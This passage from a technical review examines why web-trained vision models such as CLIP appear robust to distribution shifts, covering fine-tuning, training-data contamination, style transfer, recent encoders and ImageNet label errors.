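The gains cover several of the weaknesses that Russakovsky and colleagues had found in GoogLeNet, such as trouble with small objects. But relative to its overall accuracy, CLIP handled pose, one of the oldest problems in recognition, worse than the other models did. This is surprising given its large gain on ObjectNet, though that gain may come mostly from the changed settings rather than the unusual angles.

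For corrupted images, the best early results came from models trained on web images without captions. Noisy Student (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a large convolutional network, learned from ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled photographs. A smaller network first guessed labels for the photographs, and the large one then learned from those guesses using distorted images. Noisy Student's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 28.3%, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier model, which had pretrained on about a billion Instagram photographs and their hashtags. ResNet-50's error was 76.7%.

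Both models were also larger than ResNet-50 and more accurate on clean images, and Noisy Student had trained on deliberately distorted images. The fall from 76.7% to 28.3% is a fair measure of progress in labelling damaged photographs, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came from web data.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared networks with people in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested both on 17 sets of altered images, including noisy, blurred and stylised ones, and collected over 85,000 answers from 90 people. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Networks and people still made mistakes on different images, though in many cases they agreed more when the network had trained on ten to a thousand times more data. The gap in accuracy on distorted images had therefore largely closed by 2021,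 at least for the distortions in the study and for people who saw each image only briefly.

Model design affected robustness to corruptions more than robustness to natural shifts. Tu and colleagues tested CLIP models on corruptions computed from a scene's three-dimensional layout, such as the blur from a camera focused too near. Models with convolutional image encoders were more stable than those with transformers.

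### Losing the gain in fine-tuning

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than the best networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Fine-tuning CLIP, which means continuing to train it on labelled images from the task, raises its ImageNet accuracy but removes much of its robustness.

Radford and colleagues first tried the mildest form of adaptation to ImageNet. They left the image encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels, replacing the classifier built from encoded class names.

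| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | With a classifier trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 66.2% |

The new classifier's accuracy rose 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNetV2, the shifted set most like ImageNet, but fell on the other four still-image sets. Average accuracy across all seven shifted sets, including two made of video frames, did not improve. OpenAI compares ordinary ImageNet networks to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers, and regards this experiment as a test of that idea.

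The encoder did not change, so the features that made CLIP robust were still there, and only their weights differed. Weights made by encoding class names reflect how web captions use those words across many kinds of picture. A classifier fitted to ImageNet gives weight to anything that predicts the label in ImageNet, including typical backgrounds and framing.

Training the whole network has a similar effect. In *The evolution of out-of-distribution robustness throughout fine-tuning*, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness at many points during fine-tuning. Networks pretrained on large datasets had some effective robustness early on, and Fang and colleagues report that it then fell almost steadily. It had vanished by the end of training. While the networks were still robust, they correctly labelled about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got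 wrong, so their robustness was not just an artefact of the trend line used to measure it.

Tu and colleagues found signs of the same change in the cues the model relies on. CLIP's preference for shape weakened after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The fine-tuned models handled unusual patterns and partly visible objects better than zero-shot models did, but handled unusual textures and large objects worse. The researchers suspect that standard fine-tuning teaches the model accidental regularities of ImageNet.

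Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They keep a copy of the model's weights from before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, and average it with the weights from after, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.4. The averaged model is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the originals. It was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier fine-tuning methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet itself.

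Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network, but it works here because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and stays close to it. Feuer and colleagues add that methods of this kind still did not reproduce the robustness of zero-shot CLIP. In their own experiments, they mostly trained from random weights instead of fine-tuning.

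## Do web-trained models generalise better, or have they seen the test conditions?

According to the evidence so far, most of CLIP's advantage on shifted images comes from its training images. There are still two objections to the claim that web-trained models generalise better. First, ImageNet accuracy may be an unfair baseline for a model that never trained on ImageNet. Second, the training images may already have included the test conditions.

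### An unfair baseline

Effective robustness is usually measured as a model's accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what a baseline predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet's validation set is a mild distribution shift for a model trained on web images. The web-trained model's ImageNet score therefore understates its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. As a result, the baseline predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted set, and the difference looks like robustness.

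Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line through the YFCC models was almost always higher, as in earlier work. When they used accuracy on held-out YFCC photographs as the baseline instead, the line through the ImageNet models was mostly higher. Each group looked more robust when the baseline came from the other group's data.

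The YFCC baseline required labelled web photographs, and none existed, so Shi and colleagues made the labels much as Fang and colleagues had, by matching the photographers' tags with ImageNet class names. They set aside 50 pictures for each class that had at least 100, for a test set of 22,550 images in 451 classes. LAION has no tags, so they searched its captions instead and got 20,400 images in 408 classes. Labels made this way are noisier than those from human annotators.

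Their solution was to use both baselines together. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on the web images, the predicted accuracy on the shifted set is

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{logit}^{-1}\bigl(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\bigr)$$

Effective robustness is still measured accuracy minus predicted accuracy. The values of $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a single fit to many models, which is now a plane instead of a line.

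An example with invented weights, $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, shows how a single baseline misleads. An ImageNet network scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on web images, while a web-trained model scores 50% on ImageNet and 75% on web images. The logits of these accuracies are 1.10 and 0, so the formula predicts that both models will score 51% on the shifted images. Suppose they do, and that a weaker ImageNet network, with 50% on ImageNet and 25% on web images, also matches its prediction of 26%. A researcher who compares models with equal ImageNet accuracy will compare the web-trained model with this weaker network and credit the web-trained model with 25 points of robustness. If the researcher compares models with equal accuracy on web images instead, the ImageNet network will appear 25 points more robust than a weaker web-trained model.

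For the comparison with LAION, Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to 107 models: 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION-15M (a random sample of 15 million LAION images), and 56 on mixtures of the two. For each baseline, the table gives the $R^2$ for predicting accuracy on the shifted sets across all the models, and the average effective robustness of the 14 LAION models.

| Test set | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both baselines | Robustness, ImageNet only | Robustness, both baselines |
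|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

Averaged over the four sets, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. The single-baseline line in this study runs through all the models, whereas Taori and colleagues' line ran only through ordinary ImageNet networks. The ImageNet models therefore started at −5.05 points. They also moved to about zero, which closed the 11-point gap between the two groups.

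Adding a second predictor to a fit raises $R^2$ a little even if the predictor is useless, but with 107 models this cannot explain a rise from 0.216 to 0.982. The effect is not limited to captions, since Shi and colleagues also found it with classifiers trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. On one shifted version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet classifiers appeared 3.91 points more robust than predicted when CIFAR-10 accuracy was the only baseline, but only 0.56 points more robust when ImageNet accuracy was included.

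### Models that stayed above the plane

Shi and colleagues also tested models that they had not used to fit the plane. One was trained on all of LAION-400M by OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP. Others were SLIP models, which combine CLIP's loss with a SimCLR-style loss on altered copies of each picture, and models fine-tuned on ImageNet with the weight-averaging method WiSE-FT.

| Models | Average robustness, ImageNet only | Average robustness, both baselines | Largest remaining gain |
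|---|---|---|---|
| LAION models used in the fit | +5.96 | 0.00 | +1.77 on ObjectNet |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | +22.59 | +1.30 | +7.49 on ImageNet-R |
| SLIP, trained on YFCC-15M | +10.56 | +3.19 | +5.75 on ImageNet-R |
| WiSE-FT, starting from LAION models | +8.29 | +4.68 | +10.21 on ImageNet-Sketch |

OpenCLIP's gain on ImageNet-R was 39.80 points with one baseline and 7.49 with the second, about four fifths less. The remaining gain could be real robustness. It could also come from extrapolating the plane too far, because none of the models used to fit it had trained on more than 15 million LAION images.

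Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about SLIP and WiSE-FT. SLIP trains on altered images and WiSE-FT edits the weights directly, so it is unclear which test images should count as in-distribution for these models. Their caution is fair, but their method cannot yet be used to evaluate two of the techniques that seem to help most.

The method has other limits, most of which Shi and colleagues list. It requires knowing what every model trained on, so it can't be used on OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training images are private. It also assumes that ImageNet and the web images are closer to each other than either is to the shifted sets. Using more than two training sources would mean training many more models.

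### Why the training data still matter

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no effective robustness gain over standard classifiers. A LAION model still labels far more sketches correctly than an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane predicts this from the LAION model's higher accuracy on web images, which comes from training on them. The training data therefore still cause the higher accuracy on shifted images, although the models have no additional ability to cope with change.

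Models trained on labels and models trained on captions lie close to the same plane, which is evidence that neither the captions nor the contrastive loss explains much. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' experiments.

Using web images as a baseline creates another problem. If LAION contains many drawings, some of its held-out test images will be drawings too. A model's score on them then partly measures how well it recognises drawings, which would help explain why the score predicts accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues also suggest that the shifted test sets may be less of a shift for models trained on web images than for ImageNet networks. To settle this, researchers had to find out what LAION contains.

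### Removing near-copies of the test images

The simplest form of exposure is sample contamination, in which the training data include near-copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contained near-copies of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R and none in ObjectNet. ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 18 ImageNet-Sketch images.

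These counts are too small to explain gains of 35 points or more. But a training sketch can help without being a copy. The researchers therefore measured how similar each test image was to its closest match in the training data, using the cosine similarity between an existing CLIP model's encodings of both images. A LAION-trained model correctly classified about 35% of test sketches with no similar counterpart in LAION (similarity 0.38), and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

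That correlation supports the sceptic, but it could also arise because some subjects are both common on the web and easy to recognise. The researchers therefore deleted training images and trained new models from scratch. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with most of its internal duplicates removed. A model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on LAION-400M, with about half the compute.

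For each test sketch, they measured its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. They also added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a teapot", so that the closest match to each sketch was equally close in both collections. The table gives top-1 accuracy for CLIP models trained on the resulting datasets.

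| Training images | Images deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Without those closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

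An ordinary ImageNet network with 68.3% accuracy would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP model trained without the 8.3 million most similar images scored 44.8%. Highly similar images therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead, and for none of its accuracy on ObjectNet.

Another of their experiments suggests that a looser kind of similarity matters a great deal. They removed images from LAION-200M in order of similarity to the test sets, starting with either the most or the least similar. Removing the most similar images first lowered accuracy quickly. After the least similar half was removed, the remaining 100 million images gave an average accuracy of 50.7% over six test sets, the same as the full 200 million. Removing the similar images sometimes raised accuracy on two collections of digits, which look nothing like ImageNet, so those images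 were not simply better pictures.

The researchers also pointed out a gap in the 2023 experiment. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, they deleted very similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of other animals and objects. They did not try to remove every sketch because they saw no fair way to define the category. For example, they asked whether a sketch on a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count.

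### Training on photographs alone

A year later, the same group attempted the harder experiment in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They studied domain contamination, in which the training data include images in the same style as the test images, whether or not any are near-copies.

They first set a rule for separating photographs from renditions, based on texture. Pictures that keep fine surface detail count as natural, even if they are grainy or carry a watermark. Pictures with flat or simplified textures count as renditions. Pictures with elements of both or neither, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, are labelled ambiguous. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

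The group then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images to sort the other 200 million. They chose one to find photographs and another to find renditions, both built on a large CLIP model. Because even a small share of stray sketches would spoil the experiment, they set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the pictures it selected from a validation set were correct. At those thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions.

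Even at this strict setting, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, about 16 million pictures, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The 2023 training set, which excluded images close to the six test sets, still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million. That explains how CLIP could do so well on sketches even when trained without the images closest to the test sets.

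The classifiers produced two new collections, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. The group also cleaned the test sets, which were mixed too. In a random sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. Cleaning cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. One training set contained only photographs, two had some photographs replaced by renditions, and one was a random sample of LAION-200M. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The test photographs come from five sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The test renditions come from seven, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and parts of DomainNet, which shows 345 classes in six styles.

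| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs was slightly more accurate on photographs than the model trained on the random sample, but less than half as accurate on renditions. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions closed the gap. These training sets were designed to differ only in their share of renditions, so this is strong evidence that CLIP's high scores on sketches and paintings depend on having trained on them.

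The random sample gave nearly the same accuracy as the mixture with 13 million renditions, although by the classifiers' estimates it contained only 4.5 to 7.9 million. It also contained many ambiguous pictures, which may have helped.

The drop from 39.6% to 17.8% is an average that includes very hard test sets, and 17.8% is well above chance in tests with hundreds of classes. The model had therefore learned something about renditions from photographs. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the generalisation of web-trained models an "illusion", which is stronger than its results support. The word fits the results on renditions fairly well, but not those on photographs taken under unfamiliar conditions.

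On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as the models trained on ordinary LAION samples, so renditions do not explain CLIP's advantage on these three sets. Near-copies of test images cannot explain the ObjectNet result either, since LAION contains none. The advantage could still come from LAION photographs that resemble ObjectNet's, such as chairs seen from above and kitchen tools on beds. The experiment cannot rule this out, because its classifiers sort images by style and not by viewpoint or background. But this is the same explanation as Fang and colleagues', that the training photographs are more varied.

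The result is also relevant to the explanation based on misleading cues. Under the labelling rule, a photograph is a picture that keeps its fine texture. A model trained on 57 million photographs therefore always had texture available during training, and it did poorly on images without it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that adding more natural images is not enough to remove shortcuts such as a preference for texture over shape.

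### Mixing photographs and renditions

With both collections available, the group also varied the share of renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed. In the main text, the best overall ratio is between one rendition for every three photographs and equal numbers of each. In the caption of the corresponding figure, it is between equal numbers and three renditions for every photograph, so the exact optimum is unclear. Either way, the best ratio was similar at every training-set size they tried, and its share of renditions was far higher than LAION's.

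Another test started from a fixed number of photographs and added renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The two kinds of picture evidently share useful features, and a modest number of renditions lets a model apply what it has learned from photographs. This may be the most practical finding in the paper, since photographs are much easier to collect than renditions.

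Every model in the study used the same small transformer as its image encoder, and none trained on more than 57 million images, about a seventh of OpenAI's collection. The researchers expect the results to hold at larger scales because the ratio between the photographs-only and random-sample models was stable from 4 million to 57 million images. On the cleaned sets, it stayed around 0.4 for most kinds of rendition. The extrapolation is reasonable, but only 16 million clean renditions were available, which limits how far anyone can test it with this data.

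They also did not control which objects appeared in each collection. If LAION's teapots are mostly drawings, removing renditions also removes most of the teapots. Losing objects this way probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because the photographs-only model did at least as well on photographs of the same kinds of object.

### Transfer to an unseen style

Both sides now agree that web collections contain many renditions, that these account for much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, and that CLIP keeps its advantage on photographs when trained without them. They disagree about how well a model can handle a style absent from its training data. Training on LAION-Natural is a severe test of this because the dataset contains only one style. A model trained on paintings and clip art might do better on sketches, even if it had never been trained on any.

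Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They started with the captioned ImageNet photographs that Fang and colleagues had assembled and added pictures from DomainNet in chosen styles. They kept the number of training images about the same and always tested on the same classes. The table shows accuracy on sketches of those classes, which all the models had seen in photographs.

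| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes that are possible answers in the test | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
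| Four other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, though the model had never trained on DomainNet's sketches. This closed about two fifths of the gap between the model trained only on photographs and the one that had seen sketches of the test classes.

The second row is surprising because training on some sketches did not help at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If the possible answers include "cat" and "dog", and the model has trained on sketches of cats but not of dogs, it may learn that a sketch means one of the classes it has seen sketched, and so call a sketched dog a cat. When the researchers trained on sketches of classes that could not be answers, this shortcut no longer hurt accuracy, which rose by about 8 points.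 Exposure to a style can therefore hurt as well as help, which complicates the claim that CLIP does well wherever it has seen the test conditions.

Transfer also depended on how closely the styles were related. Some added styles raised accuracy a great deal, and others slightly lowered it. Even the most varied training did not help with Quickdraw, DomainNet's set of quick doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's intermediate layers shared few features between these doodles and other pictures, so what it had learned from other styles helped little.

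Ordinary classifiers trained on labels also became more robust with training images in more varied styles, though CLIP models did better throughout. Captions or the contrastive loss may therefore contribute somewhat, even if the choice of images matters more. The main experiments used a base set of under half a million captioned photographs, far fewer than LAION-Natural contains, but the results were consistent with base sets of about 3 million and 12 million images and with other image encoders.

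### New combinations of familiar objects

Test images can also show familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for photographs whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data but never all together. The photographs came from two standard collections used to test whether a model can find the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture. They counted an object as present in a training image if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging program found it.

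When the models searched for pictures, they did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. The gap was a little larger when they searched for captions. How often the separate objects had appeared in training predicted success on both kinds of combination. For a picture with objects $o_1$ to $o_n$, the researchers averaged the objects' training frequencies $f(o)$ by multiplying them and taking the $n$-th root:

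$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If a saddle appears in 100 training images and a bicycle in 10,000, the geometric mean of the two counts is 1,000, while the ordinary mean is 5,050. The rare object lowers the geometric mean, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are what limits a model's performance on new combinations.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the exposure argument, that CLIP recognises only scenes like those it has already seen. But a training photograph can show two objects while its caption mentions only one, and the method would then wrongly count their combination as new. The study also covers only combinations of objects, so it does not show whether CLIP can combine a familiar object with an unfamiliar style.

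Researchers have begun to look for tests that are still difficult for models trained on most of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) scored datasets by their distance from ImageNet and found that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did worse on the more distant ones. The paper considers this consistent with domain contamination, and proposes a fine-tuning method that makes the model more aware of an image's style while keeping style separate from the choice of label. However, fine-tuning on ImageNet is known to reduce CLIP's robustness, and a dataset that is far from ImageNet may still be close to the web images CLIP was first trained on.

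## How reliable object recognition is in 2026

Web-trained models have recovered most of the accuracy that ImageNet networks lost on the shifted test sets. A ResNet-101 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested scored 77.2% on ImageNet and 36.6% on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in random poses and settings. The best image encoders released in 2025 score about 89% on ImageNet and about 80% on ObjectNet.

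These newer figures come from *DINOv3* (2025), the report on a model that Meta trained on images without captions or labels. *DINOv3* compares the model with two encoders trained on captioned web images, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. The researchers froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features with ImageNet's labelled photographs, and tested that classifier on the shifted test sets. The ResNet-101 in the first row is an ordinary classifier.

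| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet labels | 77.2 | 36.6 | 4.5 | 39.8 | – |
| DINOv2 (2023), images alone | 87.3 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3, images alone | 88.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2, captions | 89.1 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder, captions | 89.3 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 22.7 |

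The last column is mean corruption error, so lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, and Noisy Student, the best early result, scored 28.3.

There is little data on human accuracy on these tests. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, put it at about 90% on ImageNet-A, which would make Perception Encoder level with people, but they mention the number only in passing. Barbu and colleagues measured 95% for ObjectNet in a pilot study, but they gave people an easier task than the networks.

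DINOv3's scores are good evidence that a model can be this robust without training on captions. It scores within about a point of the two caption-trained encoders on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and higher than both on corrupted images. The comparison does not isolate the cause, since DINOv3 is very large (7 billion weights) and the three models trained on different images. DINOv3 may also have trained on many sketches and oddly framed photos of kitchens, so its scores don't show whether a model can be this robust without seeing such images.

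These encoders might score higher without a classifier fitted to ImageNet, because fitting one lowered the original CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet by 6 points. The developers also gave the encoders images 448 or 512 pixels wide. The higher resolution probably explains some of the improvement since *DINOv2* (2023) reported 63.8% on ImageNet-A for a large public CLIP model at 224 pixels.

### Labelling ImageNet again

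Models now score near 90%, so many of the remaining mistakes could be in the labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. For each picture, the original workers had confirmed or rejected one given name. This time, seven trained annotators studied groups of related classes, wrote a working definition of each class based on its pictures, and drew boxes around any object a viewer would notice immediately that belonged to an ImageNet class. Models suggested labels, which the annotators could ignore.

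They found one listed class in 31,448 images, several in 16,666 (33.3%) and none in 1,886. The old label was wrong for 2,763 of the images with one class and 1,387 of those with several. Adding the images with no listed class gives 6,036 wrong labels, or 12% of the 50,000 images.

ImageNet's makers reported 99.7% label accuracy in 2009, but they had asked checkers only whether the named object was in the picture. A checker who is not a zoologist would probably accept a sidewinder as a Saharan horned viper. Volkov and colleagues corrected one such mistake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also redefined some classes because the labels covered several species. The "tiger cat" class, for example, contained tabby cats, oncillas and tigers. Their annotators are not species experts either, and a second round of checking is still under way.

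The table shows top-1 accuracy on the images that contain at least one listed object. Under the new labels, any valid class counts as correct. The last column covers images that have a single valid class and whose old label was wrong.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Old label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI chat model) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight chat model) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 |
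| SigLIP 2 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 35.9 |
| EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1 | 88.2 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |

Correcting ImageNet's labels raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.1 points but raised EVA-02's hardly at all. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels and had probably learned some of their mistakes. On the images whose original labels were wrong, it was 10 points less accurate than GPT-5.4.

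GPT-5.4 was still 14 points behind EVA-02 overall, and part of that gap may be due to the test format. A chat model names the object in its own words, and a separate text model matches the answer to the closest of the thousand class names. If the chat model answers "terrier" for a Sealyham terrier, the text model can easily pick the wrong breed. The 77.6% is a rough measure of how often GPT-5.4 recognises what is in a photograph.

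The annotators also marked renditions, such as toys and drawings, and their boxes let the team cut out single objects. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for renditions relative to all images with one valid class, and for cut-out objects relative to the whole images.

| Model | Renditions | Largest object in each image, cut out | Every object, cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (open-weight chat model) | −1.6 | −5.6 | −15.7 |
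| SigLIP 2 | −3.8 | −6.8 | −17.6 |
| DINOv3 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −32.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | −9.8 | −8.7 | −24.6 |
| EVA-02 | −4.2 | −10.8 | −33.5 |

Only 410 images were renditions, so chance could move any of those scores by about 4 points. Gemma 4's small drop in accuracy could therefore be chance, but EfficientNetV2's is clearly too large for that. Volkov and colleagues suggest that training with language helps models generalise to stylised pictures. The evidence is mixed, because EVA-02's accuracy fell about as much as SigLIP 2's, and EVA-02 was the most accurate model on renditions, at 87.3%.

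On the 96,051 cut-out objects, EVA-02 scored 58.0%, slightly less than Gemma 4, although it had led by 16 points on whole images. Losing the surroundings explains some of the drop. Cut-outs are also harder because they usually have only one correct answer, while a whole image may have several, and many are small background objects. The largest-object column is a fairer test, and there EVA-02 lost about twice as much accuracy as Gemma 4, the only chat model in this experiment. Borji's boxes had raised accuracy on ObjectNet, where the surroundings are random, but ImageNet objects appear in typical surroundings, which models evidently still use.

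### Label errors in the derived test sets

Most of the shifted test sets borrow ImageNet's classes, so they can inherit its problems. Volkov and colleagues estimated the damage without relabelling them. They ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, which tend to make different mistakes, and kept the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, they could check the shared answers against the new labels, which gave an error rate $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{IN}}$ for the relevant classes. On a derived set, they counted how often the shared answer contradicted the official label, $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{set}}$. If $n$ is the number of images on which the models agreed, the estimated number of wrong labels is

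$$\hat N = (\hat\varepsilon_{\text{set}} - \hat\varepsilon_{\text{IN}})\times n$$

For ObjectNet this is (8.96% − 5.30%) × 11,916, or 436 images.

| Test set | Images | Shared answer contradicts the label | Same models' error on ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 | 5.8% |
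| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 | 2.3% |

The method assumes that the two models are wrong together as often on the derived set as on ImageNet, so it attributes any extra contradictions to bad labels. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because they misled a network. Two newer models may well share more mistakes there. Volkov and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the method ignores every image on which the models disagreed, but the figures could be too high if the assumption fails.

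The same numbers give a lower bound on GPT-5.4's accuracy on these tests. On ObjectNet, the two models agreed on 11,916 images, and their shared answer matched the official label on 91% of them, so GPT-5.4 was right on at least 58% of the whole set. The lower bound is 40% for ImageNet-A and 72% for ImageNet-R. GPT-5.4's actual accuracy could be much higher.

Small gaps between models therefore mean little. Perception Encoder, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are within 1.6 points of each other on ObjectNet, where perhaps 2.3% of the labels are wrong. On ImageNet, EfficientNetV2 was 0.3 points ahead of SigLIP 2 with the old labels but 0.8 points behind with the new ones.

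Effective robustness has a similar problem. Correcting the labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 3 points for the SigLIP models, but by about 1 point or less for networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The old labels therefore understated the ImageNet accuracy of caption-trained models, and a baseline built on those scores predicts too low an accuracy for them on shifted images. This probably overstates their effective robustness by a point or two, and by less where the shifted set has the same label errors. The bias matters for CLIP's lead of about 6 points on ImageNetV2 but hardly affects its lead of 35 points on sketches.

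### Misleading backgrounds

Networks trained on ImageNet and models trained on web data may rely on different backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to find backgrounds that mislead CLIP (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). They sorted photographs of each animal by background and looked for a pair where a CLIP model was much less accurate on one background than on the other. The dataset covers 45 of ImageNet's animal classes, according to *SwordBench* (2026), and has about 13,000 images.

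CLIP models with different designs and training data all lost accuracy on the less usual backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet lost little. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's training objective does not itself add robustness, although larger models and better training data helped.

However, the comparison with ImageNet networks is biased against CLIP, much as ImageNet-A is biased against the model used to build it, because Wang and colleagues chose CounterAnimal's backgrounds for lowering a CLIP model's accuracy. A set built from an ImageNet network's worst backgrounds might well favour CLIP. The result still shows that CLIP models share particular background shortcuts.

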